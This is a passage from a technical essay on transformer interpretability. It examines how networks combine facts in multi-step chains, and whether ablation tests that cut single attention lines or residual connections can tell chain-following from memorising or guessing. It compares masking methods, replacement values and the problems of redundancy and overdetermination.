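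Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the change by the number of facts each method has to store. In the setting they analysed, training included nine two-step facts for every single fact that could form part of one. Memorising therefore means storing ten items per single fact, while the two-step mechanism needs at most two, one copy for the early blocks and one for the late blocks. Weight decay favours the mechanism that stores less, and increasing it sped up grokking. The need for two copies also explains why the network never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, even after two million steps, since training did not push it to store those facts in the late blocks.

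Michelle was already readable at the position of "wife" before grokking, when the network hardly used that information. This may help to explain an apparent disagreement with *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, which concluded that networks follow the same path before and after grokking on questions built from familiar facts. That study decoded entities from the internal states but did not replace or remove those states. Decoding can show that the intermediate entity is present, but not that the answer depends on it. The study also used a different design, in which blocks share weights. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) uses a causal method, which it calls cross-query semantic patching, to locate the intermediate entity.

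The networks in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that became accurate without recovering the intermediate entity would make good controls. The researchers produced them by adding training questions that used the reserved facts in the second step but not in the first. With further training, these networks learned new single facts but could not combine them with old ones.

### Attention to a shared token

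*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* compares two models on a task closer to the number task, since the facts are in the input. BERT has separate weights in each block, while ALBERT reuses one set in every block. Each input is a shuffled list of clauses. In logical order, the first clause gives a symbol's value, and each later clause defines a new symbol by applying an operation to the previous one. The researchers trained both models on chains of four clauses and tested them on chains of up to six. BERT solved the fourth clause perfectly but did no better than chance on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT could handle the longer chains.

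The researchers then looked at smaller versions of ALBERT and BERT, with six blocks and one attention head per block. In ALBERT, positions attended mostly to the preceding clause, as they would need to if the model followed the chain one link at a time. In BERT's later blocks, attention concentrated on one token in the first clause, regardless of which clause the model was processing.

If these patterns reflect what the models depend on, ALBERT's critical lines should connect neighbouring clauses, and BERT's should run from a single token to many others. But a large attention weight contributes little if the vector it multiplies is small, so BERT's shared token might matter much less than the pattern suggests. The researchers note that they would need causal tests to show that ALBERT runs a loop.

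### The case for memorising controls

Tian and colleagues did not report cutting lines in a network known to memorise. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much an orderly critical-line graph proves, because memorising networks might produce equally orderly ones.

The networks described above would be natural controls because their behaviour shows how they solve the task, so researchers need not rely on the cuts to classify them. Zhang and colleagues' two solutions differ on one unseen pair, Ali's networks differ in when they had weight decay, and a grokked network can be compared with a copy saved before grokking. In each case, both networks answer many of the same questions correctly, which is essential because a cut can spoil only a correct answer. An untrained network would be a poor control because it answers hardly any questions correctly.

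No published study appears to have cut attention lines one at a time in such a pair of networks and compared the graphs. The closest studies make coarser cuts or estimate the effects of cutting.

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, cut all the attention lines of one block at once by making every position attend only to itself. They tested six language models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, that could continue certain passages from their training data word for word. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, disabling attention in any one of many blocks, especially those in the last quarter of the network, greatly reduced this ability but hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. Memorised output can therefore depend heavily on attention lines, which makes sense because a model has to read the beginning of a passage to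 know which one to continue.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing memorisation with reasoning on the same task. They trained small transformers on four-digit additions and two-step questions about people, and gave 5% of the training examples a wrong answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. The networks memorised the wrong answers and still solved new problems correctly.

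Even when a network gave the memorised answer, it still computed the correct one. In the addition network, Du and colleagues could read the correct first digit from an intermediate layer about half the time, before the memorised digit replaced it in the final layer. In the two-step network, they estimated which internal connections each kind of answer relied on, and those for correct answers appeared to be a subset of those for memorised ones. Removing the intermediate person from the network's internal state also made the memorised answers less likely, although a pure lookup would not depend on that person.

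This is a serious problem for the cutting test, because a critical-line graph for a memorised answer could contain the whole path that reasoning would use. Finding that path would then not show that the answer came from reasoning. Du and colleagues' networks learned from data in which 95% of the examples were correct, and they built their memorised answers on top of a working procedure, so the problem may be smaller in a network that memorises everything. Their connections also ran between components such as attention heads and feed-forward steps, not between single positions.

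They also disabled important attention heads to test whether the memorised answers depended on an exact match with the input. They concluded that the networks spread each memory over several input tokens and intermediate results, so losing one did not necessarily erase it. If memorising networks generally work this way, cutting one line at a time may reveal only a small part of what a memorised answer depends on.

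## The cutting experiment on four-step chains

Tian and colleagues ran the cutting test on a network that answers four-step questions in three blocks. The propagation rules imply that it can do this only when the facts come in a favourable order. Its vectors hold 1,024 numbers, and it has to ignore eight of the twelve facts in each input. Tian and colleagues started from small initial weights, which had led to composition rather than memorisation in arithmetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, from the same laboratory.

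### How often the networks were right

The test starts from a correct answer, so its results depend on how the network reached that answer, and some correct answers will be guesses. With twelve facts whose second tokens are all different, a network that picked one of those tokens at random would be right one time in twelve, or 8.3%.

Tian and colleagues found almost exactly this score, 8.4%, when they gave a two-block network two-step questions, one step more than the rules allow. Their narrowest networks scored close to one in ten on three-step inputs, which contained ten facts. In the table, "blind guess" means one divided by the number of facts.

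| Blocks | Steps | Vector size | Blind guess | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,024 | 8.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1,024 | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 64 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 128 | 10% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 10% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 512 or 1,024 | 10% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 128 | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 1,024 | 8.3% | 46.1%, or 35% to 40% |

An extra block made up for narrow vectors. With vectors of 128 numbers, four blocks solved nearly all three-step questions, while three blocks did little better than guessing. This fits the rules, because four blocks can take the three steps one at a time, while three blocks have to join facts at several positions at once, so each position has more to store.

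For four-step questions, the main text of the paper gives an accuracy of 46.1% and the appendix gives 35% to 40%. Both figures remain in the revised version of November 2026. They also hide a large difference between orders. In a check on 1,000 sequences, the network got about 90% right when the order was favourable and about 20% when it was not. Since one order in three is favourable, overall accuracy should be about

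⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 20% ≈ 43%

This lies between the two published figures. If the network scored 90% on favourable orders in both cases, an overall score of 46.1% implies about 24% on unfavourable orders, while 35% to 40% implies only 8% to 15%. Blind guessing would give about 8%, so 24% is nearly three times the chance level. Perhaps the figures come from different training runs or test samples.

The discrepancy is small next to the gap of 70 percentage points between the orders, which is far too large to be a sampling accident. That gap is strong evidence even without any cutting, because the network and the number of steps stay the same and only the order changes, in a way that the rules had singled out. A network that just picked the token that never stands first in a fact, for example, could not produce such a gap.

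Tian and colleagues also count the result for five-step questions as support for their theory. Accuracy fell to 25.1%, and under the rules, three blocks cannot reach five steps in any order. But longer questions would be harder under almost any theory, so this drop is much weaker evidence than the split by order.

The five-step score also shows how often a network can be right without following the whole chain. Tian and colleagues describe the network as guessing on unfavourable four-step inputs, but 20% is too high for a blind guess among twelve tokens, so the guessing may be partly informed. In any order, three blocks can gather the first three steps, and the network could rule out those three tokens because none of them is the answer. That leaves nine candidates and a success rate of 11%. To reach 20%, the network would have to narrow the choice to about five. It could also rule out the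 start token and any tokens that come before it in the chain, since the last position can collect those too.

### One cut at a time

The researchers choose an input that the network answers correctly, mask one attention line or residual connection, and run the input again. If the answer is now wrong, they colour that line blue. If it is still right, they leave the line unmarked. They then restore the line and repeat the test on the next one. After testing them all, they draw a graph with only the blue lines.

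A complete graph for one input takes 975 runs, one for each of the 900 attention lines and 75 residual connections. None of the runs involves retraining.

Wang and colleagues had already published a similar drawing in 2024, with the attention lines that did not affect the outcome shown in grey. It showed an eight-block network that they had built by hand and never trained. They used random matrices as its buffers, gave it vectors of 10,000 numbers and set its feed-forward steps to zero. The network answered a seven-step question correctly when the facts were in natural, reversed or random order, and when irrelevant tokens were inserted between them.

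Wang and colleagues chose the weights, so they knew that this network followed the chain. Their drawing therefore shows what the graph of a network that follows the chain can look like. But that network takes one step per block, always at the last position, so it is a poor guide to a three-block network that has to merge facts at other positions first.

### The same chain in two orders

Tian and colleagues compared two inputs that contain the same chain, including the facts (59, 67), (67, 74) and (74, 42). In the first input, the order is favourable because (67, 74) comes after the other two facts. The critical lines followed the predicted route, with the other two facts meeting at the position of (67, 74) and the result going on to the last position. In the second input, (67, 74) does not come after both of the other facts. The network still gave the right answer, but Tian and colleagues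 describe its critical lines as "chaotic and disorganized".

The favourable input is the more convincing of the two. The rules predict eight critical attention lines for a four-step question, and the eight unneeded facts in a longer input add no alternative routes. Eight lines picked at random from the 900 would include, on average, only 0.07 predicted lines, so a close match is very unlikely to be luck.

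In block 1, the fact (74, 42) has to travel to the position of (67, 74), the fact one step earlier in the chain. Someone who pictured the network following the chain from the start token would not expect that line. Tian and colleagues derived it from the causal mask and the matching rules, without using the results of any cuts, so those results could easily have contradicted the graph.

If the critical lines follow only this route, they are also evidence against the model looking up the whole input or relying on a surface cue, since either method should produce different critical lines.

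This is only one input, and Tian and colleagues do not say how they chose it or how many others they examined. They also give no score for how well the drawing matches the theory, such as the share of predicted lines that were critical and the share of critical lines that the rules predicted, so readers have to judge the match by eye.

Calculating a score over many inputs would have taken very little compute. The researchers trained the network in batches of 1,000 examples, so one pass through the 5.4 million training examples took 5,400 batches. Cutting every line for 1,000 different inputs would take 975 batches, less than a fifth of that.

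With more inputs, they could also have tested a sharper prediction, that the critical lines move with the facts. Four facts can be arranged in 24 orders, eight of them favourable, and the rules give a slightly different set of critical lines for each of the eight. A network that follows the chain should produce all eight sets. If the same lines stayed critical in every order, the match in the published example would look like a coincidence of position.

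### What a correct answer means in an unfavourable order

The scattered graph is harder to interpret because the procedure can only use inputs that the network answers correctly. On unfavourable orders, this excludes about four-fifths of the inputs. According to the theory being tested, the network guessed the remaining fifth correctly by luck.

All the correct answers on unfavourable orders could be guesses, but this problem is much smaller on favourable orders. Suppose the network guesses whenever it fails to follow a chain, and is right 20% of the time when it does. To answer 90% of favourable inputs correctly, it must follow the chain on 87.5% of them and guess correctly on another 2.5%. Only about one correct answer in 36 would then be a guess.

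So the two plots probably compare a worked-out answer with a lucky one, rather than the same process under good and bad conditions. That still somewhat supports the theory, because a guess should not leave a tidy route behind. But the theory predicts only that the network cannot gather the whole chain in this order. It makes no prediction about how the critical lines should look when the network happens to be right anyway, and Tian and colleagues applied the description "disorganized" after seeing the result.

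The scatter may also arise because a correct guess wins by a narrow margin, with several other tokens scoring almost as high. Almost any cut could then change the answer, and the marked lines would show how fragile the answer was, not how the network arrived at it. If the network had ruled out some tokens by following part of the chain, cutting a line on that partial route would raise the score of a wrong token again, which might or might not change the output. The graph would then mix a few meaningful lines with accidental ones.

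Five-step questions would make a useful comparison. A three-block network cannot follow five steps under any order, yet it answers a quarter of these questions correctly. If its critical lines were scattered on every such input, scatter would be a fairly reliable sign of guessing. Tian and colleagues say they investigated both four-step and five-step questions, but the contrast they describe between the two orders concerns four-step questions.

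### From the graph to "reasoning"

Tian and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether the transformer reasons or memorises answers. For the inputs they compared, their data split had already ruled out memorised answers, because the facts (59, 67), (67, 74) and (74, 42) are all test facts and the network cannot have stored an answer that depended on them. The cuts bear on the remaining question of whether the network followed the chain, used a shortcut or guessed.

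On favourable orders, chain-following is by far the best explanation. The main evidence is the accuracy split, because it covers many inputs that nobody picked by hand. A shortcut would have to work nine times out of ten when the third fact comes after its neighbours and fail most of the time when it does not. It is hard to think of a shortcut that would do this without also joining the facts. The critical-line graph also shows the positions where the model seems to join them, which accuracy cannot show.

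The graph alone would support a much weaker conclusion, because Tian and colleagues had no memorising network for comparison. They might have been able to train one by using larger initial weights, and could then have compared the two networks on training inputs, which both can answer.

The November 2026 revision does not include such a control. It adds substantially to the theory, including a proof that a single feed-forward step, with the same parameters at every position, can do the decoding that the hand-built transformer needs. This brings the construction closer to a real transformer, but it gives no evidence about what the trained network does.

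The procedure also records only whether an answer became wrong, not which wrong answer the network gave. If cutting the line that brings in (74, 42) made the network output 74, the last token it could still reach, that would be better evidence of chain-following than if it output an arbitrary number.

Finally, Tian and colleagues do not explain how they masked a line. After removing an attention line, they may have left the other weights unchanged or rescaled them to sum to one. Each block also has two residual connections, one that carries a position's content past the attention step and one that carries it past the feed-forward step, so cutting "a residual connection" could mean removing either or both. A line may be critical under one of these procedures and not under another, so other researchers might not reproduce the two graphs even with the same trained network.

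## Ways to remove a connection

Tian and colleagues do not define "masked", a word that researchers use, along with "ablate" and "knock out", for several different operations.

### Cutting an attention line

The attention line from position j to position i carries A_ij v_j, where the value v_j is x_j W_vo. A researcher can cut this line at three points.

Score masking acts before the softmax. It sets the score for j to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so the weight becomes zero too. The softmax still makes the remaining weights add up to one, which means that they all grow by the same factor. *WISH* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of vision-language models, derives the new weight for every other position k:

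A_ik′ = A_ik / (1 − A_ij)

Weight zeroing sets A_ij to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged, so they sum to 1 − A_ij. Dividing them by that sum gives the same result as score masking.

Value replacement keeps all the weights and replaces v_j with another vector, c. If c is zero, this is the same as weight zeroing. The replacement must apply only to what position i receives, because zeroing v_j for every receiver would cut all the lines that leave position j in that block.

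One formula covers all these operations. After the cut and before the feed-forward step, position i holds

x_i + Σ A_ik v_k + A_ij c, summed over all positions k other than j

Score masking fits the formula because it has the same effect as setting c to the weighted average of the other values that position i receives. The methods therefore differ only in what they put in place of v_j:

| Method | What replaces v_j |
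|---|---|
| Weight zeroing | Zero |
| Score masking, or weight zeroing with rescaling | The weighted average of the other values |
| Mean replacement | The average of v_j over many inputs |
| Replacement from another input | The value at position j on that input |
| Optimal ablation | A constant fitted to do as little damage as possible |

### The same cut under two methods

Suppose a position gives weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to three earlier positions and almost none to itself. Cutting the strongest line by score masking changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, a tenfold rise for the two that remain. Weight zeroing gives 0, 0.06 and 0.04.

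Normalisation then rescales the result. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the position's own content and the three values are vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, and ignore the feed-forward step. Suppose also that normalisation scales every vector to length one, which *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) describes as a common simplification in theoretical work. The uncut vector has length √(1 + 0.90² + 0.06² + 0.04²), or about 1.35, so normalisation divides each part of it by 1.35. The length is 1.23 after score masking and 1.00 after weight zeroing.

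| After normalisation | Own content | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.742 | 0.668 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Score masking | 0.811 | 0 | 0.487 | 0.324 |
| Weight zeroing | 0.997 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

Even weight zeroing changes more than the line it cuts, because everything that remains grows by about a third. Score masking makes the two remaining values grow about elevenfold. The next block computes its queries and keys from these vectors, so either method can change which positions match later. To remove one contribution and change nothing else, a researcher can keep dividing by the length of the uncut vector, 1.35.

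The two methods can also disagree about whether a line is critical. Suppose the example describes the last position in the last block, the lines with weights 0.90 and 0.06 both carry the right answer, and the position already holds a wrong token with strength 0.5. Without a cut, the right answer has strength 0.96, so the model outputs it. Cutting the 0.90 line by weight zeroing reduces that strength to 0.06, so the output changes and the line counts as critical. Score masking reduces it only to 0.6, which is still above 0.5, so the output stays the same.

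Score masking can also make an irrelevant line look critical. Suppose the strong line carries nothing relevant, the position already holds the right answer with strength 0.3, and the line with weight 0.06 carries a wrong token. Weight zeroing leaves the right answer ahead, but score masking raises the wrong token to 0.6, so the output changes and the strong line counts as critical. Normalisation doesn't change these results, because in the last block it divides every token's score by the same number.

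Score masking can create a false fact. In the nine-token example, 31 59 59 67 74 42 67 74 31, position 2 can attend only to position 1 and to itself. If score masking cuts the line 1 → 2 in block 0, position 2's attention weight on itself becomes one. Its own token, 59, then enters the buffer that normally stores the first token of a fact, and later blocks could read the position as "59 leads to 59". Weight zeroing would leave that buffer almost empty.

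A different drawback of weight zeroing is that it can leave a position with a total weight of only 0.10, which never happens in training because softmax weights always add up to one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescaled the remaining weights for this reason. They studied text classifiers that used attention to combine the sentences of a document, and they worried that without rescaling, the combined vector would shrink towards zero in a way that it never did during training. When they removed every sentence, no weights were left to rescale, so they used a vector of zeros.

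One way of removing a connection can disturb a block more than another does, yet disturb the model's answer less. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found this in a model that controls robots, when cutting attention to the first token, which often receives a very large weight. On average, score masking changed the output of the attention step more than zeroing the value did, but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations. The measurement inside the attention step excludes cases where the first token received more than 99.99% of the weight, because dividing by the tiny remainder was numerically unstable. This removed about half the cases in layer 1.

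That problem could easily arise in the number task, where a position that finds a matching fact should put nearly all its attention on that fact. Score masking a line with a weight of 0.99 multiplies the other weights by 100, while masking one with a weight of 0.01 raises them by only 1%. The choice of method therefore matters most for strong lines, which are likely to include those needed to follow a chain.

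### Choosing a replacement value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement, because there is no reason to expect a network to treat it as neutral. A common alternative is the mean of v_j over many inputs. In the number task, this would blend the vectors of all the tokens that can occur at position j, which would remove the information about which token was there but keep anything that is the same on every input, such as the position code. A value from another input is more realistic than a mean, but it introduces a specific wrong token. This makes it useful for testing what a line carries.

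*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information the network needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. The false fact "59 leads to 59" is an example of spoofing. A test of whether a connection matters should measure deletion, but every method measures some mixture of the two.

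To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the internal value with the constant that does the least damage on average. If M(X) is the network's normal output on input X, M(X, c) is its output with c inserted, and L measures the difference between the two, the constant is

c* = the c that minimises the average of L(M(X, c), M(X)) over all inputs X

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds the fixed replacement vector that does the least average damage. Provably, no other replacement chosen without regard to the input does less. Any such method inserts either one fixed vector or a random choice among several, and the average damage from several vectors cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from another such method must therefore come from spoofing.

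This extra damage can be very large. Li and Janson removed single attention heads and feed-forward steps from GPT-2-small, a language model, while it completed sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the component's output with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean, and 17.7% as much as replacing it with values from randomly chosen inputs. By this measure, most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to losing a component comes from the replacement. The figures may differ for single attention lines, which carry much less than a whole head.

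The proof does not cover score masking, which replaces the removed value with a weighted average of the other values, because that average depends on the input. Score masking could therefore do less damage than the best constant, but the tenfold rise in the example shows that it can also do a lot of damage.

Optimal ablation also requires much more work. For individual connections, Li and Janson fit one constant per sender and use it for every receiver. A three-block network that reads 25 tokens would need 72 constants, each with 1,024 numbers in Tian and colleagues' four-step network. Because each constant is the best one only on average, it may still distort the network's computation on the particular input that a critical-line graph shows.

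### Cutting a residual connection

Write x for what a position holds at the start of a block, a for everything that arrives by attention, and f for the feed-forward step. A researcher can cut the residual connection past attention, cut the one past the feed-forward step, or remove x from the block's output while still letting the feed-forward step read it:

| Cut | Result before normalisation |
|---|---|
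| None | x + a + f(x + a) |
| Past attention | a + f(a) |
| Past the feed-forward step | f(x + a) |
| Past the whole block | a + f(x + a) |

The predicted critical lines for the nine-token example assume that a position loses its own content but keeps what attention adds. Cutting the residual connection past attention fits this assumption best. If the connection past the whole block is cut instead, the feed-forward step still receives x and might restore the lost content.

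Cutting the residual connection around the feed-forward step removes much more, because it also discards what attention has just delivered, unless the feed-forward step reproduces it. In block 1, for example, position 8 receives 59 and 42 from other facts. Cutting the residual connection at position 8 in that block is predicted to be harmless, but this cut could remove both tokens and make the answer wrong.

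Cutting a residual connection can badly disrupt the transformer that Tian and colleagues built by hand. Its feed-forward step outputs the desired result minus the step's input, and the residual connection adds the input back. Without that connection, the next block receives a vector with the input still subtracted, which it was not designed to process.

Where the cut takes effect also matters. The vector x continues along the residual connection, but it also supplies the position's query, key and the value it sends to other positions. Cutting x for the output only, as the prediction assumes, leaves all three intact within the block. If a researcher instead sets x to zero before the block, the position's query and all its scores become zero. The last of 25 positions then gives every position the same weight, 0.04, and can no longer look anything up. Other positions also lose access to its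 content, so the researcher has in effect deleted the position.

Replacing x with zero or with its mean can also lead to different conclusions. In block 0, x is the sum of a token's vector and a position's vector. Replacing x with zero removes both, while replacing it with the mean over many inputs removes only the identity of the token. In a network whose later layers match positions, such as Wang and colleagues' four-block network, a residual connection could be critical when x is replaced with zero only because it carried the position.

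Whatever the method, cutting a residual connection usually disturbs a network more than cutting an attention line. The residual connection carries everything a position has gathered since the first block, at full strength. Attention weights add up to one for each receiver, so for 25 positions they average 25/325, or about 0.08, including the weight each position gives itself. In the example with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, removing the position's own content leaves a vector that is 99.7% first value after normalisation, up from 66.8%. Cutting the weakest attention line would hardly change the vector. General disruption is therefore more likely to explain a spoiled answer after a residual cut than after most attention cuts.

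Cutting a residual connection may not remove a position's own content, because the position can also attend to itself. In later blocks of the hand-built transformer, W_vo leaves vectors unchanged, so this content arrives with strength 1 through the residual connection and A_ii through attention. Cutting the residual connection lowers the total strength from 1 + A_ii to A_ii.

Even if self-attention still carries a position's own content after the residual connection is cut, the network may not be able to use it. Tian and colleagues' proof that one feed-forward step can serve every position requires a position's own content to have a strength above one and everything else to have a strength below one. A researcher can test whether self-attention makes up for a missing residual connection by cutting both and comparing the result with cutting only the residual connection.

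### Attention knockout and leakage

Serrano and Smith tested whether large attention weights explain a classifier's decisions. They removed either the sentence with the highest weight or another chosen at random, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their main model, neither removal changed the class for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. This surprised them because the models usually attended to ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that several sentences often pointed to the same class, so any one of them would have been enough.

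In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied score masking to transformers and called it attention knockout. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly continued with "Apple". They then blocked the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", or to the other words, in all attention heads at once. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position thus seemed to receive information about the relation, "is owned by", before information about the subject.

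Each of these cuts covered nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Geva and colleagues chose such wide cuts because, if a cut covers only one layer, the same information may already have crossed in an earlier one. They also remark that zeroing values has effectively the same blocking effect as knockout. Both stop the direct transfer, but only knockout strengthens all the other lines into the same position.

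*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* used score masking more broadly, letting each token attend only to itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it. This tested whether a model solving arithmetic problems needed anything beyond the current step and the previous result.

Information can still reach a position indirectly, through other positions, when a line is cut in every layer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language model that answered yes/no questions about images. They used score masking to stop the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2%. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the direct route to the question mattered.

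Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the drop was not larger because the tokens between the question and the answer could still read the question, and the answer position could still read those tokens. The model may also have had little accuracy to lose, since random guessing would get about 50% of yes/no questions right. When the question came before the image, cutting the direct route to the question made no difference, but cutting the route to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points.

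The nine-token example shows how such a detour works. Suppose a researcher cuts the line from position 2 to position 9 in all three blocks. Under the propagation rules, position 4 receives 31 from position 2 in block 1. Positions 4 and 9 now both hold 31, so in block 2 position 4 can pass on 59, which the cut was meant to keep out. This is too late for a three-block network, because position 9 needed 59 before block 2 to find the rest of the chain. With a fourth block, it could still reach the answer.

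Tian and colleagues' test cuts each attention line in only one block, so information can still pass between the same two positions in the other blocks. The prediction of which lines are critical already accounts for this, but a prediction for lines cut in every block would need a separate calculation.

### How much results depend on the method

The best evidence comes from research on circuits, which are small parts of a network that are thought to perform a task on their own. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They list six choices that define an ablation, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions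 affected.

They then retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The original study had reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. With other reasonable methods, this score could exceed 100% or fall below zero. The score also rose as they used more sentences to calculate the mean replacement.

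Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections mattered only because it carried information about token positions. Replacing its content with zero destroyed that information, so by this test the connection was necessary. Replacing it with content from another input made no difference, because the positions were the same. Both results are correct because the two replacements test different things. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

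Later studies have found similar problems. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing descriptions of Python functions. The researchers had found these circuits by inserting values from altered prompts. When they used mean replacement instead, a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00. They note that the results fit a pattern in which the choice of method matters more as more connections are cut.

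The number of connections a method affects can matter just as much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits in two ways, by keeping only the selected connections and by keeping every connection that leaves a selected component. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second method. The corresponding mistake with attention lines would be to zero a value for all receivers and attribute the damage to one line.

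Cutting one line at a time avoids some of these difficulties, because the rest of the network stays in place. It also avoids a problem with removing connections cumulatively. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that an automated search of that kind produced substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visited attention heads changed. Tian and colleagues restore each line before cutting the next, so the order cannot affect their result. But Li and Janson also removed one component at a time, and the damage still varied severalfold depending on the replacement value.

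### What a report of the test should specify

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their ablation procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. For a critical-line graph, other researchers would need to know:

- whether the cut acts on the score, the weight or the value, and whether the remaining weights are rescaled
- whether it affects one receiver or all of them, and one block or several
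- which residual connection it removes, and whether the queries, keys and values still use the position's content
- what replaces the missing content, and which inputs supplied any average or fitted constant
- whether normalisation uses the new length of the vector or the uncut one
- how far the right answer was ahead before the cut

Repeating the test with a second method would also help. For an input of 25 tokens, cutting each of the 900 attention lines once by score masking and once by weight zeroing takes 1,800 short runs. The graph could then mark the lines for which the two methods give different results.

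## Why important lines go unmarked and unimportant ones get marked

Even when two masking methods agree on every line, the resulting graph can mislead. The test cuts one line at a time, so it misses any line that has a substitute. It also records only whether the answer stays right, so a line can be marked critical on just one of two inputs even if cutting it does the same damage on both.

### Lines that back each other up

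Suppose two lines lead to the same position. In an AND arrangement, the position needs both. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough, for instance because both carry the same token.

| First line | Second line | Answer with AND | Answer with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Right | Right |
| Cut | Intact | Wrong | Right |
| Intact | Cut | Wrong | Right |
| Cut | Cut | Wrong | Wrong |

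Cutting one line at a time covers only the two middle rows. It marks both lines in the AND arrangement but neither in the OR arrangement, so an OR pair looks the same as two lines that do nothing.

The nine-token example, 31 59 59 67 74 42 67 74 31, contains two OR pairs under the fuller version of the propagation rules. In block 0, the attention line from position 1 to position 9 duplicates what the residual connection at position 9 carries, and the attention line from position 5 to position 8 duplicates what the residual connection at position 8 carries. Cutting any one of these four lines preserves the answer, but cutting both lines in either pair loses it.

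Under these rules, 11 of the 135 lines are critical, but those 11 alone could not produce 42. With only those lines, position 9 would have lost 31 and position 8 would have lost 74. The network needs 13 lines, the 11 critical ones plus one from each of the two pairs, so there are four possible sets.

When a cut can only remove information, a line is critical exactly when every set of lines that can produce the answer includes it. The critical-line graph therefore shows only the lines that all these sets share, which may be far fewer than any one set contains.

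### Overdetermination

Philosophers call this difficulty overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. On the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so neither throw counts as a cause. Cutting one line at a time applies this definition to a network, so when either of two lines would have been enough to produce the answer, both go unmarked.

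In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. A network can similarly have a backup that contributes nothing until something else fails. To find the backup, a researcher has to cut the first line, leave it cut and test the others again.

Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. More often, several causes of one effect add up, so each makes a measurable difference, but scoring answers as right or wrong loses that difference.

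A toy transformer shows how. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built one with two attention heads that contribute 1 and 1.5 to a total of 2.5. Suppose that this total is the score of the right answer, and that the heads do not affect the wrong answers:

| Best wrong answer | After cutting the 1 | After cutting the 1.5 | The pair looks like |
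|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5, right | 1, right | OR |
| 1.2 | 1.5, right | 1, wrong | One useful line and one useless line |
| 2 | 1.5, wrong | 1, wrong | AND |

The two heads do the same work in every row, and only the strength of the competing answer differs. Apparent redundancy in a critical-line graph may therefore only mean that the model's answer scored well above the competing one.

Mueller argues that the test may miss important lines systematically, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The number task gives some reason to expect this. In the nine-token example, 31, 59, 67 and 74 each occur twice in the input, while 42 occurs only once. Lines that carry the repeated tokens are more likely to have a substitute, so a graph could easily omit parts of the chain and still show how the answer reaches the output.

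A line can also go unmarked because its effect disappears further on. Dependence does not always pass along a chain. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

This matters when researchers want to know how a network builds an intermediate result. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, found an internal feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but its graph showed nothing leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis but measured effects on the feature instead of on the model's answer. This revealed a sequence of earlier features. The first responded to particular numbers, later ones to lists of numbers, and the last to increasing lists. In the number task, researchers could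 similarly check whether position 8 still holds 42 after block 1, as well as whether the final answer is right.

### Networks that compensate for a cut

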